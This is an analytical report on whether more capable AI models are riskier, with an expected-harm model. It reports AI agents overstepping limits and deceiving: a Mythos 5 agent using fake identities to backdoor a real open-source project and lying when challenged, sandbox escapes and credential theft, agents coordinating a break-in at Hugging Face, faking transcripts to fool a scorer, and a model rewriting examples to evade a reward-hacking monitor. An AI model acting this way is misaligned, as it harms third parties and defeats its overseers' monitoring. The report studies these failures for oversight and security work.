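Anthropic gives three reasons why a more capable model can be riskier. It can cause greater harm when it acts on a bad intention or a dangerous misunderstanding, especially if it is good at cybersecurity. It often chooses methods that the average user finds less intuitive, which makes casual oversight harder. And because it works well with more independence and wider access, users are tempted to supervise it less. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us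 About AI Loss of Control Risk* condenses this argument to the first reason, that more capable models can do more harm if they fail.

The expected-harm formula shows why Anthropic's two claims are compatible. Better alignment lowers p, the rate of misbehaviour. Greater capacity for harm raises h2, the harm from an incident that nobody catches in time. Unfamiliar methods and lighter supervision both lower d, the chance of catching it. Wider access can also raise h2, and more use raises N, the number of tasks. Anthropic's own reasoning is similar but simpler. It estimates how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and, separately, how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security.

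### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an older model misbehaves in one task in 1,000, and overseers catch nine incidents in ten. A caught incident costs 1 unit and a missed one costs 100. The expected harm per task is:

0.001 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100) = 0.0109

A newer model misbehaves in only one task in 5,000. However, overseers catch just seven of its incidents in ten, and a missed one costs 300:

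0.0002 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 300) = 0.0181

The newer model misbehaves a fifth as often, but its expected harm per task is about two-thirds higher. Overseers miss three times as large a share of its incidents, and each missed incident does three times as much harm. Together, these changes make the average incident about eight times as harmful, which outweighs the fivefold drop in frequency.

| Model | p | d | h2 | Expected harm per task |
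|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1/1,000 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.0109 |
| Newer | 1/5,000 | 0.7 | 300 | 0.0181 |
| Newer, with detection restored | 1/5,000 | 0.9 | 300 | 0.0062 |
| Newer, with missed harm held to 100 | 1/5,000 | 0.7 | 100 | 0.0061 |

If overseers can again catch nine in ten incidents, the newer model becomes much safer than the older one. The break-even point is a detection rate of about 82%. Keeping the harm from a missed incident at 100, perhaps by keeping the model away from the most valuable systems, would reduce risk about as much as restoring detection. Better training could also make the newer model the safer one, but only if it misbehaved in fewer than about one in 8,300 tasks.

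These figures are per task. Even with detection restored, the newer model would do more total harm than the older one if it did more than about 1.8 times as many tasks. That could easily happen, since people tend to give more work to a model that does it well.

Real values are hard to get. The 0.3% rate of destructive actions can't serve as p for ordinary work because Anthropic designed the scenarios to elicit such actions. A few dozen incidents, most involving earlier versions, also don't give a reliable estimate of the average damage.

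### What remains when access and supervision stay the same

The seasoned guide in Anthropic's analogy is dangerous partly because clients choose harder routes with that guide. On the same easy route with a similar party, the seasoned guide would almost certainly be safer than a novice. So the analogy mainly explains the risk of giving a capable actor harder work in more dangerous places, which is the operator's decision.

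As Mythos Preview proved reliable, Anthropic chose to use it broadly, often with wider access and less frequent human involvement than it had allowed earlier models. If the company had kept the permissions and review schedule it used for Opus 4.6, this part of the added risk would have largely disappeared.

Managers might not keep checking every step of a more capable agent's work, since much of its appeal is that it needs less attention. A security team that relies on those checks may find after a few months that they have stopped. The team could deal with this by requiring a formal decision before anyone widens an agent's access or reduces its supervision. An advocate of equal controls could accept this requirement, since it would also be sensible for a trusted employee.

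The capacity for greater harm is harder to attribute to the operator. In addition to the sandbox escape, early versions of Mythos Preview obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, in some cases by inspecting the memory of running programs. The PocketOS agent found its access token in a file that anyone on the machine could have opened. Extracting a credential from memory takes more expertise, so two actors with identical permissions may gain quite different access. The guide analogy leaves this out, because a guide's skill does not make an easy path more dangerous.

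The evidence that skill makes misbehaviour harder to notice is more mixed. Before internal deployment, reviewers found that an early version sometimes falsely claimed to have completed steps, or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. Its competence made these lapses harder to spot, but they were still detectable. Anthropic also ran SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long written reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8%. The increase is real but small, and the test measures what a model can do when told to be secretive, which may be quite different from what it normally does.

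Other results suggest that detection may be easier. Mythos Preview made fewer misleading claims about its own actions than earlier models did. In an automated audit of simulated scenarios, the final version never took a highly destructive action without fully disclosing it. When a model reports its own mistakes, d is higher even if the model's methods are hard to follow. With the same supervision, d might therefore fall much less than in the worked example, where it drops from 0.9 to 0.7.

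Anthropic attributes the risk to the model's increased capabilities and to the new uses they make possible, but it does not separate the effects of skill from those of access. The distinction matters because a security team can refuse a new use, but it can't deploy the model without its skills.

### Doubts about the alignment assessment

The argument that Mythos Preview is better behaved depends on tests that missed some of its worst behaviour. Because the model's capabilities had improved so much, Anthropic added a 24-hour review before making it available in internal coding tools. During the review, only a small group could use the model while specialists ran about a dozen kinds of assessment. The specialists found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic admits that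 it did not know the level of risk when it first deployed the early versions.

Anthropic's explanation is that long sessions on networked computers are hard to imitate in automated tests, and that testers need many sessions to see rare behaviour. It still considers the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models, with more tests inside realistic coding tools. It also changed the model's training to discourage destructive shortcuts and attempts to gain extra permissions. It did not base the new training exercises on its evaluations, so that better scores would be less likely to reflect practice on the test.

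A model may also behave better when it suspects a test. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and estimated that, in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, the model privately considered the possibility that it was being tested. Anthropic considers this rate low enough that, together with its other evidence, it still has a reasonably comprehensive picture of the model's behaviour. That reasoning is fair for everyday recklessness, but it is less reassuring about a model that would misbehave only when it was confident that nobody was testing it.

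In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on a later assessment, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues that a model's awareness that it is being tested undermines the tests most when the model is dangerously misaligned. His earlier view was consistent with Anthropic's general finding. In *Claude Mythos*, he had described the model as highly aligned for practical purposes, by the standards of language models.

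The evidence from training also had problems. Anthropic checks training transcripts for reward hacking, in which a model earns credit by cheating on a task. In a trial, a key component of its monitor caught about 90% of known examples often enough for them to count as a severe issue. Anthropic then let Mythos Preview rewrite examples that the monitor reliably caught, over up to ten rounds and with access to the monitor's reasoning. About 40% of them fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor.

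During reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards successful behaviour, a technical error also let the scoring software see the model's written reasoning in about 8% of episodes. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks might learn to leave out things that would lower its score. Anthropic does not know how much this affected Mythos Preview. It says that such errors are not a significant safety risk at the model's current level of capability, but that the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

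Readers may also wonder how much to trust Anthropic's assessment of its own model. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the independent evaluation group METR, which had access to some non-public material, judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. The review covered a different danger and earlier models, so it doesn't refute the April rating of Mythos Preview, but it does suggest that Anthropic's published arguments don't always adequately support its conclusions. On the other hand, a company that only wanted to make its model look good probably wouldn't have published such an embarrassing list of incidents.

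A large error in the measured rate of misbehaviour would outweigh every other factor in the worked example. If the newer model actually misbehaved in one task in 1,000, despite its test results, its expected harm would be 0.0907 per task, about eight times the older model's. Even with detection at 0.9, its expected harm would be 0.0309, nearly three times the older model's.

### How the ratings have changed since April

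Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic had rated the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", so the April rating for Mythos Preview was an increase within the same category. The next few models stayed in that category, although their behaviour did not improve steadily. In testing, for example, Anthropic found Mythos 5 slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview and still sometimes reckless or destructive.

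Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, again rated alignment risk as very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated 24 July, reported that the company had assessed Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, as very low risk. Anthropic saw no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5, which was no more capable overall than Fable 5.

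In August, Anthropic raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office objected that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months.

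According to Mowshowitz, the August report breaks the risk into the probability that misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that Anthropic's safeguards do not prevent. This closely matches p × h2 × (1 − d), the part of the expected-harm formula that covers missed incidents. For the newer model in the worked example, that part equals 0.018, almost the same as the result of the full formula.

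Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. Uncertainty alone does not increase expected harm in the formula. If d is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1, the average harm is the same as if d were known to be 0.9. But an intrusion that goes unnoticed for three months is a reason to lower the estimate of d, which justifies a higher rating.

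Anthropic's internal monitoring also gives some reason for caution about d. Mowshowitz recounts that one automated check flags suspicious activity and a second filters out false alarms, after which human researchers examine about 50 cases a week. The second check reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the categories Anthropic tested, it also discarded most of the genuine problems. Without a filter of this kind, the researchers would have far more alerts than they could read, like the developer with 1,000 approval requests a day.

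Mowshowitz is inclined to call the overall risk "medium". He also doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions. Without strict definitions, readers can't easily tell how large the August increase was, or whether another company means the same thing by "low".

On 1 September, Anthropic kept the higher rating in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. In an automated audit, Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5 and slightly worse than Opus 5. It was also among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert tasks undetected. Anthropic took these abilities as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. As in April, a model that behaved better than its predecessor received a higher risk rating, but this time Anthropic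 attributed the increase to its uncertainty after the incidents.

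## The same access given to different models in UK AI Security Institute tests

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview wider access than earlier models, so it's impossible to tell from that case how much of the added risk came from skill alone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, runs tests that are closer to a controlled comparison. It puts models of different capability into the same simulated computer network, with similar tools and starting access, and records what each one does.

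AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* separates tests of ability (what models can do) from tests of tendency (whether they actually will misbehave). A locksmith can open most front doors but may have no tendency to burgle houses. In the expected-harm formula, tendency sets p, the rate of misbehaviour, while ability mainly affects how much harm an incident does and how likely anyone is to catch it.

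### How far each model gets through a network

AISI assigns models to break into simulated networks called cyber ranges, so success shows ability, not misbehaviour. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps ending in control of a whole corporate network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AppSec Adventures' summary of AISI's findings, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts in AISI's tests.

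A small gain in reliability can have a large effect on a long task. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at each of the 32 steps and has to stop at its first failure. With a 96.3% chance per step, it finishes 30% of the time, and with 98.4%, it finishes 60% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty, so this is only an illustration. With only ten attempts, luck alone would also produce a gap this large more than a third of the time if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally able.

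In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted route to the goal. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but two OpenAI models did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A setup error gave the Astra models more initial access than AISI intended, though they still had no login credentials.

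This is strong evidence that one actor can do far more than another with the same permissions. It is weaker evidence about the damage a model could do to a real company, because the range had automated protection but nobody watching for intruders, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. Such a team would have had some time to respond. The median run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, so a team that needed a full day could have interrupted a typical run by the older model but not by the newer one.

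### Whether more capable models break rules more often

AISI has also counted how often models cheat on its cybersecurity tasks. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking an explicit rule to reach the goal by a shortcut. An automated monitor read each model's reasoning and actions. Every model sometimes tried to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

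More capable models did not attempt to cheat more often than less capable ones. AISI infers that training methods, including alignment training, substantially affect this behaviour. The monitor may have missed some attempts, so the rates are minimums, and a model that hides its cheating well would appear to cheat less than it does. Even so, the result is evidence against a simple rule that more capable models have a higher p. AISI adds that the consequences could become more serious even if the rate stays the same, for much the same reasons that Anthropic gave for Mythos Preview.

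Results from sabotage tests were similarly uneven. Mythos Preview was more likely than earlier models to continue sabotage already under way, but AISI did not see the same tendency in Opus 4.7, which is newer than Opus 4.6.

### The live-internet runs of July 2026

An incident in July 2026 gave AISI evidence about behaviour towards real people. It was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, spread over 10 runs. The number of runs per model makes the counts easier to interpret:

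| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The project and its maintainers had no connection to the test. The agent created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the effort lasted 34 hours. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used another of its identities to vouch for the work. The maintainer rejected the change.

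AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says several cases only narrowly avoided harm and depended on human vigilance to do so. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

The shares in the table are not reliable estimates of each model's tendency. The Hacker News notes that AISI doesn't present the split as a comparison and hasn't established that the two models faced matching conditions. Some runs also had faulty instructions that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. The runs were not independent either, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A single agent's decision may therefore have contributed to several of the nine Mythos 5 runs.

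Sol's two actions were also much less serious. OpenAI says they involved real accounts and services outside the range, which the model did not need for the task. It also says the setup the model built on the public internet did not work.

The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and missing classifiers. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. It had not told the agents to avoid contacting or deceiving people, though most human security testers would not need that instruction. The permissive setup doesn't explain why five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs between them, though about nine runs each is too few to show that they never would.

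### Replaying the decision to attack

Anthropic and AISI later investigated the incident. Anthropic restarted the task from the moment of decision in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack on the open-source project in 83% of the replays. Three other models did so in between 0% and 13% under similar conditions, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Starting an attack takes less skill than completing one, so the gap probably reflects tendency more than ability. But the starting point came from Mythos 5's own work, and the other models might rarely have reached it by themselves. The 83% is therefore the rate at one unusual moment and can't be used as p for ordinary work.

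AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions and repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The rate of attack did not fall (The Indian Express, *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, 2026). When researchers asked whether going ahead would cause harm, the model often agreed that it would and then went ahead. It also justified attacks by wrongly concluding that the targets were simulated. AISI called this motivated reasoning and observed it more often in Mythos 5 than in less capable Anthropic models.

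In this case, unlike in the cheating study, a more capable model did have a worse tendency. Generalising from one incident would be risky, but a warning is clearly not a reliable control for this model. Mythos 5 carried on even though it had the relevant fact, whereas GitLab's engineer stopped within seconds of realising which server he was on.

### The Astra simulation

AISI's September 2026 study recreated a similar opportunity for misconduct without risk to real people. It tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, along with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, in an isolated simulation without internet access. Astra's cyber classifiers were switched off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* explains that the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task. It could then keep working within the permitted scope or attack simulated external software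 outside that scope.

Astra completed an attack on such software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). If Astra and Sol had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48 each, with 14 completed attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. These counts are inferred from the percentages, not published. With 48 runs each, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, so the difference would probably not be due to chance, but its size would be quite uncertain.

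Help Net Security adds that AISI then changed the instructions to explicitly limit the test to listed local systems. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on outside targets, which is reckless under the definitions used here.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In a company, such a request could go to someone with the authority to refuse. It would at least give the company warning of what the agent was considering, and could raise d if someone read it in time.

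The main limitation AISI identifies is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. A model might attack more freely because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or hold back because it thinks evaluators are watching. AISI also says that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, so the rates do not describe the product customers use.

OpenAI's own tests were more favourable to Astra. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls Astra better aligned than Sol and reports about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* objects that the launch announcement left out the independent findings, although the system card included them. Both results can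 be right, since Astra may overstep less than Sol in everyday coding but more in a difficult hacking task that has already gone badly, much as Anthropic could rate Mythos Preview both better aligned and riskier. An organisation therefore needs a value of p for the work it plans to assign, because an average over other work could mislead it.

### More attempts or more successes

A higher rate of completed attacks can come from more attempts, more success per attempt, or both:

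completed attacks per run = a × s

Here a is the share of runs in which the model attempts an attack, and s is the share of those attempts that succeed. The figures below are invented, but each row reproduces the reported 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol.

| What differs | Astra: attempts (a) | Astra: success (s) | Sol: attempts (a) | Sol: success (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency only | 48.7% | 60% | 10.5% | 60% |
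| Ability only | 40% | 73% | 40% | 15.8% |
| Both | 45% | 64.9% | 20% | 31.5% |

If the gap existed only because Astra was more inclined to attack than Sol, better training or a firm refusal from a supervisor might close it. If Sol were just as inclined to attack but less capable, a company would gain more by restricting what either model could reach. The evidence suggests that Astra differs in both inclination and ability. AISI, as quoted by Help Net Security, found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity at a higher rate than the older models, which suggests that it made more attempts. The Zero Energy results suggest that Astra would also succeed more often, though breaking into a network and deceiving a software maintainer are different skills.

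Counting only completed attacks can also hide a bad tendency, and would have made Mythos 5 look harmless in the July runs. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, notes that Mythos 5 did not solve its task in any of the runs with unsanctioned behaviour, partly because of human vigilance and partly because it ran out of its computing allowance. Its attack on the open-source project also failed.

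### The missing human group

None of these tests gave a group of people the same access. The 20 hours for "The Last Ones" is an estimate of how long the work would take a person, not how often people would break the rules. Professional security testers work under contracts that define their scope, and they can lose their jobs or face prosecution if they exceed it, so their p is probably low, but nobody has measured it under these conditions.

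An experiment could supply the comparison by assigning security testers and AI agents to the same simulated network. Both groups would get the same starting permissions, tools, written scope and summary of earlier failures. The outside world would also be simulated, so nobody could harm a real maintainer. Researchers would randomly vary whether the task was solvable within the scope and whether a request for permission received a vague automated reply or a clear refusal. They would record attempts, successes, simulated damage and the time from the first forbidden step until a monitoring team noticed.

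The human group should include both novices and experts. If experts did more damage than novices when they overstepped, skill would matter in humans as well as in AI agents, and a company might reasonably watch its best engineers more closely too. If human experts and equally skilled agents still behaved differently, something other than skill would explain the difference. To isolate the effect of speed, the researchers could compare humans and agents once with equal time and once with an equal number of actions.

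The time required is a serious obstacle. A study would need about 43 runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between Astra and Sol. At 20 hours each, 43 people would need 860 hours, and testing novices and experts as separate groups would double that. Even if none of the 43 people broke the rules, the true rate of rule-breaking could still be as high as about 7%. That result would show that people overstep less often than Astra did in the simulation, but not that they overstep less often than Sol.

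## The Hugging Face intrusion by OpenAI's agents and its late detection

AISI's hardest simulation had nobody watching for intruders, so it could not measure how quickly people would respond. A real case from July 2026 gives some idea. Agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools had raised an alert two weeks earlier.

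OpenAI and Hugging Face each published an account of the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published a third, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after spending six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

### How the intrusion unfolded

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Each exercise requires an agent to use a particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", a string of characters that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the test without its cyber classifiers to find out what the models could do. The agents worked in sandboxes that had no direct internet access and were supposed to keep them apart from each other, but many of them downloaded software packages from the same internal server.

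Agents had begun misusing that server in the spring, during training. In May, according to OpenAI, an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note on the server asking whether another agent had a copy. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the server became an improvised message board.

| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for each other on the package server, then used it to reach the internet | An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
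| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the server and scanned the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found an unauthorised administrator account and took the server offline |
| 6–7 July | Made a few failed attempts to reach the internet | OpenAI opened a rebuilt server and resumed its cyber evaluations |
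| 8–10 July | Reached the internet, set up a new message board and found Hugging Face credentials that people had left in public | OpenAI's account mentions no alert |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure | A second alert from the monitoring tool led OpenAI to stop the evaluation |
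| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and disclosed its role |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials for several of its services and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. When it published the disclosure, the company did not know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, after it contacted Hugging Face about some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack.

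The accounts differ on some dates. OpenAI's report says it first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues say that Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, while Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* dates containment to 16 July. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had responded "earlier this week", which fits 13 July better.

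### What the agents were trying to do

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The company inferred that the agent was trying to steal the test's solutions. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed.

Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' written reasoning, describe a much larger group with a slightly different motive. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

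Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without doing the exercises. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts (the step-by-step records of their work) and disqualify anyone who had cheated. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

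The two explanations of motive overlap. Wijk and colleagues had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30. The motive matters to OpenAI, which has to fix the training, but Hugging Face would have had to shut the intruders out either way.

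Most of this conduct was reckless as defined here, because the agents ignored obvious limits to get a passing score. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents showed restraint. One refused to take part, and another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but continued to use stolen credentials. A third vetoed another agent's plan to email the owner of a private dataset, which it considered social engineering, and the other agent dropped the idea.

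The agents' efforts to falsify their transcripts look more like misaligned behaviour. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those Wijk and colleagues examined, contained faked commands or results. All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests, though they could have missed subtler ones. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and rarely wrote about hiding from people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the faked transcripts unless the graders and monitors rely on a separate record.

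Wijk and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their work. The transcripts were so long that they had to use AI agents to analyse them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The analysis contained errors, and they could not rule out deliberate deception. They believe they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. They could not query the research model, and their agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though they say it removed nothing important without a note saying so. In a footnote, they say that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

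### Speed

The agents' speed does not explain why the alert of 27 June failed to prevent the intrusion. They first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, so OpenAI had two weeks after the alert to stop them. A slower intruder would have had the same two weeks, but might not have reached Hugging Face in that time.

Speed mattered much more on 19 July. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later, at 17:37, which is not especially slow for a Sunday. By then, the agents had read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a protected store. They had also taken control of an underlying server and created a new administrator account. The agents began stealing the secrets no more than two hours and 40 minutes after the alert.

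OpenAI has since set itself shorter deadlines. It wants monitors of the agents' reasoning to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding a problem, and it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Had OpenAI met both deadlines on 19 July, the evaluation would have stopped at about 13:03, about 100 minutes before the 14:43 entry that records the theft of the secrets.

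An agent ran its first command on one of Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. By 20:18, agents had obtained keys to the company's code repositories and its private network. In under 13 hours, they went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. A security team that reviewed its alerts on Monday morning might still have interrupted a single human intruder, but it would have been far too late to stop the agents from gaining this access.

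As at Knight Capital, the damage accumulated, and detection and reaction were slow compared with the agents. Luck helped limit the harm at Hugging Face. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, suddenly stopped running. Wijk and colleagues think some unexpected external process probably killed them. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

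### Technical knowledge

The agents began with little more than permission to download packages and gained administrator control of the server by finding several weaknesses that its developer did not know about. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, writes that the developer credited OpenAI staff in its release notes with finding eight weaknesses, though the agents did not necessarily find all of them during the incident.

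Most employees could not have done this with the same access, but a skilled security researcher might have. Willison reports that Hugging Face thought a human attacker could have found and used the same flaws in its systems. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly says that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, rather than its methods. It adds that exposed service credentials enabled much of the intrusion once the agents could run commands, and recommends remedies including least privilege and short-lived credentials.

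Ordinary permissions stopped some of the agents. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol got into a Hugging Face server but was denied permission when it tried to read a wider set of secrets. However, OpenAI had given many workloads the same package-server credential, which made the agents' first steps easier. Some of what looks like superior knowledge therefore came from excessive access, which OpenAI could have reduced without making the agents less capable.

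### Hundreds of copies sharing what they found

The clearest difference from a human with the same access was the number of agents. The main message board was created late on 8 July. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. Another agent reproduced the method and posted the details, and hundreds of agents switched to the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period took part.

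Each agent could therefore start from the best result that any of them had achieved. A group of agents can also try hundreds of approaches at once and needs only one to work. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 7,677 reconstructed actions on 11 July, or about one every 11 seconds. A person taking one action a minute for eight hours would complete 480, so the day's activity equals the work of 16 people. The true total is higher, since Hugging Face could recover only some of the actions, but the count suggests that much of the attack's apparent speed came from the number of agents.

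Some agents became managers. One with a large computing budget assigned hundreds of tasks, roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents developed rules for reserving shared equipment and objecting to risky plans, and later a way of signing messages to prove who had sent them. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help the others. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time.

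Coordination often broke down, though. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. Another accidentally posted under someone else's name and set off an unwanted action. The group also wrongly predicted a wave of system resets, based on very little evidence.

The agents' willingness to keep quiet may matter more than their efficiency. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some thought that reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no way to do it. If 700 people knew about a break-in and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody would report it would be less than one in 1,000. The real chance would be higher because people in a group influence each other, but a company can still usually expect a large human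 conspiracy to leak. It can't expect the same from hundreds of copies of a model that share a disposition to stay silent.

### What OpenAI had assumed

The package server connected the agents to each other and to the internet. OpenAI had expected the sandboxes to keep the agents apart and the server to reduce their contact with the outside world. An employee who checked only each sandbox's network settings might have concluded that the agents were isolated.

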